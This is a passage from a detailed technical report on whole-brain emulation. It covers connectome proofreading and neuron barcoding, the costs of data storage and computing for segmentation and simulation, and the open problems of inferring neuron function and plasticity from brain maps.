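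In tests on past corrections from MICrONS and FlyWire, the program put at least 90 percent of the tissue on the correct side in 42 percent of the mouse cases and 43 percent of the fly cases. The best competing methods reached 36 and 38 percent. Most automatic repairs would therefore still need a person's attention.

ContactCut could still save that person time. A second version offers a basic division and up to five alternatives. For the mouse, the best option on the list scored 0.83 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the human correction, compared with 0.66 for the program's single automatic choice. Choosing from a short list should be faster than placing the cut by hand, but Ko and colleagues did not measure the time saved.

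### Giving each neuron a barcode

Barcoding makes neurons easier to tell apart. Payne and colleagues compare ordinary tracing to following a subway line on a black-and-white map. Barcoding is like giving each line its own color, so that a traveler can follow it through a crossing or pick it up again after a gap.

E11 Bio's system, PRISM, uses 18 proteins that fill the whole cell and that antibodies can tell apart. The researchers inject a living mouse's brain with a mix of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of these proteins. A random selection of the viruses infects each neuron, which then makes the corresponding proteins. Because each protein can be either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. After the mouse's death, the researchers expand the tissue fivefold and stain it in repeated rounds.

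Software then uses the barcodes in two steps. During segmentation, they help it separate neighboring neurons, which quadrupled the distance it could trace without an error. Afterward, it compares the average barcodes of nearby fragments and rejoins those that match. Together, the two steps account for PRISM's eightfold gain over single-color images. In simulations, the software could also use barcodes to reconnect fibers across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometers, which would help with damaged slices.

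Matching fragments by barcode repairs splits better than merges, because a merged object has a mixture of two barcodes. Park and colleagues therefore set the software to avoid merges at first, even if that meant more splits, and then used the barcodes to repair the splits. In one test area, this reduced their measure of split errors by 60 percent but nearly tripled their measure of merge errors, which had been very low.

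The pilot study had three important limits. Only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the sample had any barcode, and about 80 percent of those had a unique one, so roughly 40 percent of all the cells could be told apart by barcode. The eightfold gain applies only to labeled neurons and is relative to single-color light microscopy, not to the best electron microscope images. The gain is also small for a human axon, since it would leave about four of the 33 errors in the earlier example of a 10-centimeter axon.

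Duplicate barcodes become more common as the number of neurons grows. Park and colleagues estimate from simulations that if the virus labeled a million cells, there would be only about 100,000 unique barcodes. Payne and colleagues suggest doubling the number of proteins, which would allow 2³⁶, or 69 billion, combinations. That is far more than a mouse needs but fewer than the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. If every combination were equally likely, 90 percent of human neurons would have a unique barcode with 40 proteins:

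2⁴⁰ = 1.1 trillion combinations, and e^(−86 billion ÷ 1.1 trillion) = 0.92

In the pilot, each protein appeared in only about 22 percent of the labeled cells, which makes duplicate barcodes more likely. At that rate, the calculation gives a requirement of about 65 proteins. Fewer would be enough if the software compared only fragments that were close together, since two neurons with the same barcode are rarely neighbors.

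Recording more proteins also requires more imaging. The pilot took 12 rounds to record 18 barcode proteins and five synaptic markers. Twelve passes over a human brain would raise the cost of the microscopes from $800 million to $9.6 billion at ExA-SPIM's speed, or from $36 billion to $430 billion at LICONN's. Some of those passes would record synaptic proteins that the program needs anyway.

The greatest obstacle to using barcodes in a human brain is that the neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive. A donor would have to receive the viruses before death, and the viruses would have to reach nearly every part of the brain. The pilot study labeled only half the cells in a small region around one injection. Zanichelli and colleagues list gene delivery and ethical barriers among the reasons researchers can't control individual neurons with light in living people, and whole-brain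 barcoding would face the same problems on a larger scale. A terminally ill volunteer might consent, but the procedure would be hard to justify before someone had shown it was safe and effective in other primates.

Barcodes could still help a human project indirectly. A barcoded mouse brain would show which fragments belong to the same neuron without anyone tracing them by hand. The program could use thousands of these examples to test software for tissue without barcodes, and also to train it if the AI freeze allows further training of narrow tools.

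### How accurate the map has to be

Nobody knows how many tracing errors an emulation could tolerate. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and there is no accepted accuracy target for the wiring either. The required accuracy greatly affects the cost, because the last errors are the most expensive to find. In the fly, *Autoproof* achieved 90% of the benefit for 20% of the cost.

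A split at a random point on an unbranched axon cuts off half of its synapses on average, if they are spread evenly along it. One uncorrected split in every ten axons would therefore remove about 5 percent of synapses. Losses on that scale may be tolerable, since people who lose much more brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. But a model with fixed synapses couldn't adapt to the loss as a living brain can. Tracing errors are also likely to be most common in long, thin axons, so they could remove most of one type of connection while leaving others intact.

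Merges are probably less tolerable, because they create cells that no brain contains. A merged neuron might receive signals from the eyes and pass them to a region that controls movement. At one merge per ten neurons, up to a fifth of all neurons would be fused to another.

The required accuracy also depends on whether the emulation must reproduce a particular person. The detailed wiring of healthy brains varies from person to person, so a generic emulation might still work if an error replaced one plausible connection with another. In an emulation of a particular person, the same error could erase part of a memory.

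Researchers could start to measure this tolerance now by adding splits and merges to the finished fly map and finding out when a model built from it stops responding correctly to the taste of sugar. The limits might be different in a human brain, but the experiment would cost very little and would show which errors do the most damage. Proofreaders could then look for those first. If most of the harm came from merges and from splits near the start of an axon, for example, they could leave millions of small broken twigs alone.

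## Storing the images and buying the computers

The disks for a single-color scan of a human brain would cost about $13 billion at 2023 prices, or about $130 million if the program compressed the images heavily. Tracing the neurons would probably cost tens of billions of dollars in computing, although one published estimate is under $5 million. Running the finished emulation at the speed of a living brain might cost $175 million to $700 million a year.

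### A zettabyte of images

The size of the raw images is

data = brain volume ÷ voxel width³ × bytes per voxel × number of colors

A single-color scan uses one byte per voxel, which can record 256 shades of gray. The brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ ten-nanometer voxels, so the scan would take up 1.2 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). With 15-nanometer voxels it would take up 0.36 zettabytes. Voxels of 25 nanometers would reduce the total to less than 0.1 zettabytes but are too coarse for tracing.

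Each extra color adds as much data as the first. LICONN's three colors would produce 3.6 zettabytes, and the 30 labels in Freeman's plan would produce 36. Zanichelli and colleagues also allow two bytes per voxel, which doubles every figure.

Scaling up from real samples gives similar totals. The cubic millimeter of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped produced 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), which scales to 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain:

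1.4 PB ÷ 1.05 mm³ × 1.2 million mm³ = 1.6 million PB

*On human nanoscale synaptome* describes images of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex that took up more than 2 petabytes. At that rate, images of a human brain would take up at least 2.4 zettabytes. Tavakoli and colleagues recorded 68.6 billion voxels in 83,825 cubic micrometers of expanded tissue, which scales to about 10²¹ voxels for a human brain. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an older estimate of about 2 zettabytes.

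Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 forecast that the world's total digital storage would be about 16 zettabytes in 2025. A single-color scan would fill 7.5 percent of that total, and a 30-color scan would need more than twice as much. Schons estimates world storage more loosely, at tens to hundreds of zettabytes.

### What the disks would cost

Collins and colleagues estimate that storing a human brain's raw images would cost $2.26 billion, using a 2023 hard disk price of $11 per terabyte. That sum would buy only 0.21 zettabytes, enough for voxels about 18 nanometers wide at one byte each. The next table lists costs calculated at the same price for other scans.

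| What the program keeps | Size | Disks |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nanometer voxels, one color | 1.2 zettabytes | $13 billion |
| 15-nanometer voxels, one color | 0.36 zettabytes | $3.9 billion |
| 10-nanometer voxels, three colors | 3.6 zettabytes | $40 billion |
| 10-nanometer voxels, 30 colors | 36 zettabytes | $400 billion |
| 10-nanometer voxels, one color, compressed 100-fold | 12 exabytes (0.012 zettabytes) | $130 million |

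Each extra dollar per terabyte would add $1.2 billion to the cost of the first scan. An order this large might well raise the price, since it would be a noticeable share of all the storage in the world. Tape is usually cheaper than disk but slower to search. At a hypothetical $5 per terabyte, storing a single-color scan on tape would cost $6 billion.

The disks also need servers, buildings and power. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the hardware for storing 10 exabytes on site would cost $100 million to $500 million, or $10 to $50 per terabyte. At the higher price, storing the uncompressed scan would cost $60 billion, which is more than the cost of some of the microscope fleets that could produce it. Backups would double or triple the total, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

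Moving the data is less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a one-year scan in one color, at two bytes per voxel, would produce about 600 terabits per second. Google has demonstrated 13,000 terabits per second within a data center. Thirty colors would require 18,000 terabits per second, but compressing the images at the microscope would reduce that to about 140. A five-year scan would need only a fifth of these speeds. The program would have to put its computers next to its microscopes, because these are speeds for networks inside a data center, not links between cities.

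### Compressing or discarding the images

With 100-fold compression, the memo's estimate for a human scan is 10 exabytes. Cloud storage at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $2.4 billion a year:

10 million TB × $20 × 12 months = $2.4 billion

Less than three months of that rent would pay for the memo's most expensive on-site system, so a program lasting several years should buy its own.

Compression on this scale looks achievable for electron microscopy. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks images 128-fold without making the later tracing worse. Such strong compression has to discard information, and Schons counts on only about twofold compression if every voxel must be exactly recoverable. An image can lose a lot of detail and still show where one neuron ends and the next begins, but the lost detail might include the sacs of neurotransmitter inside a synapse, which could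 help predict the synapse's strength. Zanichelli and colleagues think early projects will probably have to keep enough raw data to show such structures, in case an emulation needs them. The 128-fold figure also may not apply to images of expanded tissue with many colored labels, where a faint dot can be a receptor.

A more drastic option is to trace the neurons as the images arrive and then delete the images. Payne (2024) argues in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* for converting images into a more compact form as they arrive, because storing the raw images of even one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. At the memo's cloud price, storing 500 petabytes would cost $120 million a year, so $1 billion would cover about eight years.

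Deleting all the images of the first human brain would not be worth the savings. Proofreaders need them to settle doubtful cases, and without them the program could not trace the brain again with better software later. If it had kept the expanded gels, it could image some blocks a second time. This would take one microscope about five days per cubic millimeter at ExA-SPIM's speed, which nobody has yet achieved at the necessary resolution.

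The program could compromise by keeping the raw images for a few months, until software had traced them and people had checked a sample, and keeping a compressed copy permanently. A five-year scan would produce 60 exabytes every three months, so the temporary store would need about $660 million of disks, which the program could reuse. Three permanent copies at 100-fold compression would take another $400 million. The total would be about $1.1 billion for one color, and each further color would add the same amount unless the program stored it more coarsely.

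The finished map would be far smaller than the images. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes reducing 26 teravoxels of fly brain images (a teravoxel is a trillion voxels) to a 26-megabyte list of which neurons connect to which. The same millionfold reduction would turn 1.2 zettabytes of human brain images into 1.2 petabytes. Schons estimates 1 to 10 petabytes for a human map. Recording the amounts of 30 proteins at each of 170 trillion synapses, at one byte each, would add about 5 petabytes. The map and the protein data would together fit on disks costing less than $200,000.

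### The computing bill for tracing

Published figures for the cost of segmenting a human brain differ by a factor of at least 8,000. The higher figure comes from scaling up Schons's current estimate for a mouse brain by volume:

1,000 GPUs × 1 to 2 years × 2,400 = 2.4 million to 4.8 million GPU-years

At the memo's price of $2 per GPU-hour, a GPU-year costs $17,520 and the whole job costs $42 billion to $84 billion. Finishing in five years would take 480,000 to 960,000 GPUs. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia data-center GPU) by the end of 2026. The program would need between 1 and 2.5 percent of that total.

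The memo's own estimate for the same job is 30 to 300 GPU-years, or $0.5 million to $5 million, and it treats the cost as negligible next to the microscopes. It assumes that the software needs 1,000 arithmetic operations per voxel and that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second:

10²¹ voxels × 1,000 operations ÷ 10¹⁵ per second = 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 GPU-years

The table shows what each estimate implies about the software. The last column and the first two figures in the middle column are calculated.

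| | The memo | Schons's mouse figure, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels per GPU per second | 1 trillion | 8 million to 16 million |
| Operations per voxel, if GPUs run at full speed | 1,000 | 63 million to 126 million |
| GPU-years for a human brain | 30 to 300 | 2.4 million to 4.8 million |
| Cost | $0.5 million to $5 million | $42 billion to $84 billion |

The disagreement is therefore about how much computing each voxel takes, and the memo's figure is too low. Segmentation networks work in layers, and each layer combines values from a voxel and its neighbors. A small layer that takes in 12 values per voxel, looks at a block of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels and puts out 12 new values needs 7,776 operations per voxel:

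27 neighbors × 12 inputs × 12 outputs × 2 operations = 7,776

One such layer would use up the memo's allowance nearly eight times over, and these networks have many layers.

The assumed speed is also unrealistic. A GPU segmenting a trillion voxels per second would have to read a terabyte of images every second. By the memo's figures, an H100's memory can move only 3 terabytes per second, and the network also has to write and reread its intermediate results for every voxel.

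Current practice supports the same conclusion. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI-Guided Brain Mapping* reports that researchers used up to 1,024 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer, each with several GPUs, to segment a teravoxel. They hoped to segment a thousand times as much with the full machine. At the memo's speed, a single GPU would segment a teravoxel in one second.

The memo derives its 1,000 operations per voxel from flood-filling networks, which grow one neuron at a time from a starting point and visit the same voxels repeatedly. It estimates that these networks need 100,000 operations per voxel, then assumes that a newer method needs 100 times fewer. *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation* (Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced that method. Its network predicts affinities as usual, but during training it also learns to predict the neuron's local diameter,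 elongation and direction, which makes the affinities more accurate. The newer method may well need 100 times fewer operations, but the starting figure of 100,000 is much too low. A hypothetical 20-layer flood-filling network with 32 values per voxel needs about 1.1 million operations each time it visits a voxel. Fifty visits would bring that to 55 million, close to the range that Schons's estimate implies.

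Payne's figures also support the higher estimate. He starts from the Wellcome study's figure of $800 million for aligning and segmenting a mouse brain, and he expects the newer method to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. If that saving applied to the whole $800 million, the work would cost $8 million to $80 million for a mouse brain and $19 billion to $190 billion for a human brain. Schons's estimate for a mouse brain, also a projection, works out to $18 million to $35 million.

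Schons's mouse estimate has already fallen more than 100-fold since 2022, so it probably includes most of the gain from the newer method. Dividing his figure by another 100 would probably count most of that gain twice.

Still, $42 billion to $84 billion may be too high for a program with this much reason to economize. Suppose engineers built a network that needed 1 million operations per voxel, visited each voxel once, and ran at 30 percent of the GPU's full speed. Segmentation would then cost about $2.2 billion:

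1.2 × 10²¹ × 10⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 10¹⁵) = 4 × 10¹² seconds, or 127,000 GPU-years

A cheaper network might make more errors, and with proofreading expected to cost $630 billion or more, it makes no sense to save on computers by giving the proofreaders more work. Using 15-nanometer voxels would also save money, cutting Schons's scaled-up figure to between $12 billion and $25 billion, again at some risk to accuracy.

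Neither estimate properly covers aligning 1.2 million separately expanded blocks. According to the memo, alignment should cost less than segmentation, but there are no good public estimates for a whole brain.

### Running one emulation

The largest simulation so far is the Fudan University model, which treated each neuron as a single point with no branches. It used 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest speed, five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Schons attributes the slowness to the time it took to move data between GPUs.

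The cost of an hour of the emulation's experience is

cost = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × slowdown

At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour for each GPU of that older type, an hour of simulated activity would have cost $0.9 million to $1.7 million. An emulation has to run much closer to real time to be affordable.

The memo estimates the hardware for a more detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses can change as the brain learns. If the computer updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, it would have to read 27 exabytes per second from memory, which would take about 9 million H100s. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times per second, so at least 99.9 percent of those updates would change nothing of interest. An event-driven program avoids most of the reading and arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it.

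Memory capacity then becomes the limit. The computer has to hold the state of every synapse, including the quiet ones, which takes about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this requires roughly 40,000 H100s. The memo's lower estimates assume that the program can delete the weakest synapses. The table uses the memo's rounded GPU counts, and the first and last columns are calculated.

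| Share of synapse data kept | Memory | GPUs | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | $700 million |
| About 57% | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million |
| About 29% | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | $175 million |

The memo's central estimate is 20,000 GPUs, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after losing that many synapses. Until someone does, 40,000 is the safer number to budget for. GPUs with more memory would reduce the count. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could hold the full 3.5 petabytes, though each costs more to rent than an H100.

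All these costs assume that the emulation runs in real time. The memo suggests that it might run up to five times faster, which would cut the cost of 20,000 GPUs to $8,000 per hour of experience. On the prediction site Metaculus (2019), 41 forecasters expect the first hour to cost a similar amount, $7,620, in whatever year the first emulation arrives. No large simulation has come near this speed. If the emulation were as slow as the Fudan model at its slowest, an hour of experience on 20,000 GPUs would cost almost $5 million.

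More detailed neurons would also cost more. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, simulating the neurons alone would take about 230,000 H100s even at full speed, or $460,000 per hour, because neurons must be updated continuously whether or not they fire.

The program would also have to pay for fitting the model's parameters before the emulation could run properly. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate of this cost because it depends on the model, the recordings and the fitting method. Fitting could require simulating parts of the brain many thousands of times, so it might cost more than running the finished emulation for its first year.

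## Learning how the mapped neurons behave and change

A finished connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but a running model also needs values for how strongly each synapse acts, how readily each neuron fires, and how both change with experience. Nobody can yet derive those values from a map, even for a worm with 300 neurons. Learning how might cost anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to more than $10 billion, and extra money would speed up this work much less than it would speed up imaging.

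### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Electron microscopy misses most of the chemistry, including which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors detect it, and which ion channels (proteins that let charged atoms into and out of a cell) are in the surrounding membrane. These molecules help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires, so two neurons with the same shape and connections can behave differently.

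Some signals bypass the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein fragments that can drift to cells the releasing neuron doesn't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues, who switched on individual worm neurons with light and watched how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, they found that signals often took routes the connectome did not predict, because chemicals also carried them outside the synapses. Some neuropeptides act within seconds, so modelers can't treat them all as slow background. As of 2025, no worm simulation included neuropeptides.

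Existing maps are also incomplete for gap junctions, the tiny channels that link two neurons electrically. Hormones arrive through the blood, so a map of the brain doesn't show where they come from or when they arrive. Glia appear in the images, but researchers know little about what these cells compute. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suspects that they compute a lot but slowly, in which case simulating them would take more memory than processing power.

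All this missing information ends up as parameters that modelers have to set. Schons says that a detailed digital neuron can easily have 50,000 of them. At that level of detail, a fly brain would have 7 billion parameters and a human brain about 4 quadrillion:

86 billion neurons × 50,000 = 4.3 × 10¹⁵

Recordings are rarely enough to determine so many numbers. Several incompatible settings may fit the same data, and most would give wrong predictions in a new situation. Passive recording often can't show which is right, because two neurons that fire together may be driving each other or both responding to a third. Experimenters can tell the difference by switching neurons on and off, but a fly has about 20 billion possible pairs to test. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose using the connectome to narrow down which pairs to test. Only 0.01 percent of fly neuron pairs share a synapse, so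 if unconnected neurons barely affect each other directly, about 2 million pairs remain. The worm experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

### Fast signals and slow learning

Brains change on several timescales at once. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Over the next second or so, a busy synapse may temporarily strengthen or weaken. Over minutes to hours, longer-lasting changes in strength begin to store what the animal has learned. Over days to weeks, new synapses grow and old ones disappear.

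A generic brain with fixed synapses needs only the first two. Physiologists have had good equations for electrical signaling since the 1950s, so the main difficulty is finding the right parameters for each cell and deciding how much detail to include. For learning, the equations themselves are in doubt. Existing rules describe how synapses change when an experimenter stimulates them in a standard way, but nobody knows how well they describe changes during normal brain activity.

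Almost all the evidence from animal models so far concerns fast signaling.

### The worm

Biologists have had the worm's connectome since 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of the animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, began trying to build one in 2011. Its digital worm can crawl, but as of the project's last major published description, in 2018, the neurons drove the body without receiving sensory feedback from it. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project used data from other species for many of the channel values.

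BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, connects a simulated worm's brain, body and environment in a loop. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, inside a virtual body with 96 muscles. The digital worm zigzags toward attractive chemicals much as a real one does. But its builders checked only five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and extended those results to similar neurons. They then adjusted the synapse strengths until activity across the network resembled a real worm's, so those strengths could be wrong in ways that wouldn't show up in one kind of movement.

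A third group tried to do without the biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what a worm's neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or 14 seconds. Doubling the training data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. From this, Zanichelli and colleagues report, predicting 180 steps (about two minutes) would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The figure can be reproduced by assuming that a prediction nine times as long needs an error nine times as small:

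log 9 ÷ log 1.57 = 4.9 doublings, and 2^4.9 × 284 worms ≈ 8,400

Recording that much is practical in worms. At 16 minutes per animal, a typical session in one large dataset, it would take about 2,200 hours. The estimate matters more as a warning about larger brains. If the trend holds that far, predicting two minutes of activity in 300 neurons would take recordings from thousands of nearly identical animals. No program could make comparable recordings in people. However, the networks did not use the connectome, and a model that started from the real wiring might need much less data.

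It is hard to say how much the slow progress on the worm should lower expectations for a crash program. Some of the slowness comes from neglect. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after more than a decade, and Schons notes that it depended on other scientists' data and had no say in what they collected next. Nobody could switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and tracking individual neurons in a wriggling animal is still difficult. The worm is also an odd test case, since most of its neurons don't seem to fire the sharp pulses that human neurons do, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses. A well-funded team might succeed where volunteers have not, but until one does, the worm is the clearest evidence that a complete wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain.

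### The fly and the fish

Fly models are more encouraging. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built the Berkeley model from the FlyWire connectome, with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each digital neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses in the map sets each connection's relative strength, and a prediction of which chemical the neuron releases determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The team fitted only one number, a scale factor for all synapses, so that strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

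With that single adjustment, the model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right. These included which neurons would respond to a taste and which ones a fly needs to feed. The model also predicted that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments then supported this. A model can therefore make useful predictions before anyone has measured the strength of each synapse.

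But the result covers much less than a fly's full range of behavior. The tests concentrated on the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already understood well. Most of the virtual brain is silent, so a signal doesn't have to stand out from constant background activity as it would in a real fly's brain. The model also treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal and leaves out gap junctions. A 91 percent score on mostly short chains of cause and effect doesn't show that the model would stay accurate if it ran for an hour.

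Another fly model suggests a way to fill in missing parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) combined partial wiring maps of the fly's visual system into a network of about 45,000 neurons. They didn't know how strongly each type of cell acted on the others, so they estimated these strengths by training the network to detect motion in film clips. Cells in the trained network then responded to light, dark and direction of movement as real fly cells had in earlier experiments. Performance depended heavily on having the correct wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit. This approach works when modelers know what a circuit is for and can write a suitable training task, which nobody could do for most of the human cortex.

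Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) used one larval zebrafish's wiring to model about 3,000 neurons that help keep the eyes still. Their very simple model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish, which supports the idea of a generic emulation. A purely statistical approach transferred less well between individuals. When researchers trained a network on 1.4 hours of recordings from one fish to predict its brain activity, adding data from two more fish did not improve the predictions.

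In May 2026 the Allen Institute still described the existing models of whole worm and fly brains as basic. For mice, it cited a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, about 0.3 percent of the brain's neurons.

### How few neurons anyone can record

For flies and fish, researchers can check a model against recordings from a large part of a living brain, or at least from any cell type they choose. In larger animals, they can record from very little of the brain. The table combines figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

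| Species | Neurons recorded at once | Share of the total | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 150 | 50% | About 2 |
| Zebrafish larva | 70,000–80,000 | 70–80% | About 1 |
| Fruit fly | 1,500 | 1% | 8–12 |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million | 1–2% | 6–10 |
| Human | Hundreds to about 1,000 | About 0.000001% | 1,000 or more |

The largest recordings are also slow. Most use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein glows when calcium enters an active neuron. The glow lags behind the electrical pulse and blurs several pulses into one. Schons puts the ideal at more than 40 measurements per second for hours at a time. Voltage imaging tracks the electrical signal directly and has reached 200 measurements per second in a quarter to a third of a fish's neurons, but so far only in a single fish.

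These fluorescent methods need genetically altered neurons, so recordings in people rely on electrodes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and can record about 300 to 1,200 neurons, or at most one in every 70 million in the brain.

Waiting for better instruments would take too long. At the seven-year doubling time that Kording and colleagues found, it would take about 43 years to go from recording 1 million mouse neurons to recording all 70 million, and about 180 years to go from 1,200 human neurons to 86 billion. Even then, there would be too much data to manage. Schons calculates that recording a whole human brain at cellular resolution for three hours would produce about 100 zettabytes, some 80 times as much as a single-color scan of its structure.

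### Predicting function from structure

The program would therefore depend on predicting how neurons function from their structure. Schons compares training a model to do this to training speech recognition software, with maps in place of audio and recordings of the same neurons in place of transcripts. The speech recognition program Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio.

The best direct support comes from Holler and colleagues (2021), who measured how strongly one neuron's signal affected another in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. They found that larger synapses were stronger. If this relationship holds across the brain, a scan already provides a usable estimate of synapse strength, one of the most important missing numbers. That estimate would not cover other neuron behavior, such as how quickly a neuron recovers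 after firing or how it responds to dopamine, and would be of little help in predicting how a synapse will change next week.

Schons proposes testing the wider idea by recording two one-millimeter cubes of brain in each of a series of animals. One cube would come from a fixed list of regions, so that software could compare individuals. The other would come from a different region each time, until the series had sampled the whole brain. Researchers would record each cube for about 10 hours while the animal rested, moved, looked and listened, then map it with molecular labels.

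Data can be measured in cubic-millimeter-hours, the volume recorded times the hours of recording. Each animal would supply 20 cubic-millimeter-hours (2 mm³ × 10 hours). Schons doesn't know whether a working prototype would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000. He thinks better methods might cut the cost to between $500,000 and $5 million per cubic millimeter, compared with the $100 million MICrONS spent on its first one. The last three columns are calculated.

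| Data needed | Animals | Tissue mapped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm³-hours | 5 | 10 mm³ | $5 million to $50 million |
| 1,000 mm³-hours | 50 | 100 mm³ | $50 million to $500 million |
| 10,000 mm³-hours | 500 | 1,000 mm³ | $500 million to $5 billion |

Schons's $50 million to $100 million feasibility study would collect 50 to 500 cubic-millimeter-hours of data. That should be enough to show how fast predictions improve with more data, and therefore whether a full program belongs in the first or last row of the table.

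Existing instruments can't do all of this. Schons wants at least 200 measurements per second throughout each cube, and voltage imaging at that speed has so far covered only smaller volumes. Calcium imaging covers enough tissue but is much slower, and it usually yields only a few hours of data per animal, in short bursts. A program that started today would have to accept worse recordings or spend its first years developing better microscopes.

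Even good recordings may not be enough. Many neurons extend well beyond a one-millimeter cube, so much of their input comes from cells outside the recording. Neuromodulators change from minute to minute and leave little trace in dead tissue. Schons calls the approach unproven and says it might fail entirely, although he knows of no more promising way to emulate large brains.

Researchers could test the method more cheaply on small animals such as flies or fish. They could hide part of a nearly complete recording, predict that part from the map, and compare the prediction with the recording. Success would not guarantee that the method works in people. Many properties of neurons are similar across species, but Schons expects the program would still need to study primates or lab-grown human tissue.

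### Which molecules to label

If each imaging pass captures two labeled proteins, every protein on the list adds about $400 million to the cost of microscopes at the speed ExA-SPIM might one day reach, or $18 billion at LICONN's measured speed.

Estimates of the list's length vary widely. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who helped popularize connectomics, has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, and that researchers could tell how each type behaves from its shape alone. In that case, the scan would need few labels or none. Dalrymple doubts this, because much of what a person remembers probably lies in the relative numbers of receptors at individual synapses, and these numbers differ between neurons of the same type. He expects at least dozens of membrane proteins to matter. Schons treats 500 as a reasonable upper limit for relevant molecules of all kinds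 but says the real number is unknown.

| Proteins labeled | Passes | Microscopes at ExA-SPIM's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | $12 billion |
| 100 | 50 | $40 billion |
| 500 | 250 | $200 billion |

Researchers could shorten the list of proteins to label by studying small animals. They could map the animals with as many labels as possible, then withhold one label at a time from the prediction software and see whether its accuracy falls. Labeling each protein in the human scan would cost $400 million, so a $100 million study that eliminated one unnecessary label would save four times its cost.

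Holler's result gives some hope for Dalrymple's luckier case, in which software could predict a synapse's receptors from its size. But Dalrymple points out that only direct measurements of receptors can show whether this is possible, so the program would need good molecular labeling at first, even if it could later do without it.

### The rules of plasticity

Plasticity is harder to study, because a detailed map shows each synapse at only one moment. Researchers can follow some synapses in a living animal for weeks with microscopes, but not all of them, and not with the molecular detail of a scan.

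Some of the changes also happen on timescales that a short experiment would miss. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, describes how animals learn to avoid a food after it makes them sick. The aversion forms if nausea follows a few hours after the meal, but not within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a likely explanation in neurons that process taste. A new flavor sets off two chemical processes in them that begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One fades after about 3 hours and the other after about 8. Someone who tested these neurons for a few seconds at a time would see them respond differently to identical inputs for no apparent reason.

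Some memories may be stored outside synapses. A commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue cites the textbook *Principles of Neural Design*, which describes how a worm learns a new preferred temperature by adjusting the chemistry inside a neuron over several hours. A model that could change only the connections between neurons could not reproduce this kind of learning.

Slightly wrong plasticity rules would probably not stop an emulation from thinking, at least at first. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines disrupt memory formation but leave people able to talk, and lack of sleep has a similar effect. An emulation with faulty plasticity might resemble a person permanently on an unfamiliar drug. Because each change in a synapse affects the activity that causes the next one, errors could also build up in ways that a test lasting a few minutes would not detect.

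One way to learn the rules is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a controlled way, wait, and preserve and label them to see what changed. Each dish provides only one measurement because taking it kills the cells. The earlier estimates of $100 million to $10 billion for this work rest on rough assumptions. A microscope that spends half an hour on each measurement can make about 17,000 a year and costs $200,000 to $500,000. An automated system for growing cells can supply 200,000 samples a year and costs $1 million to $5 million. Supplies cost $30 to $50 per measurement in bulk.

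| | 1 million measurements in a year | 100 million measurements in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | 60, for $12 million to $30 million | 6,000, for $1.2 billion to $3 billion |
| Cell-growing systems | 5, for $5 million to $25 million | 500, for $500 million to $2.5 billion |
| Supplies | $30 million to $50 million | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Total | Up to about $100 million | About $5 billion to $10 billion |

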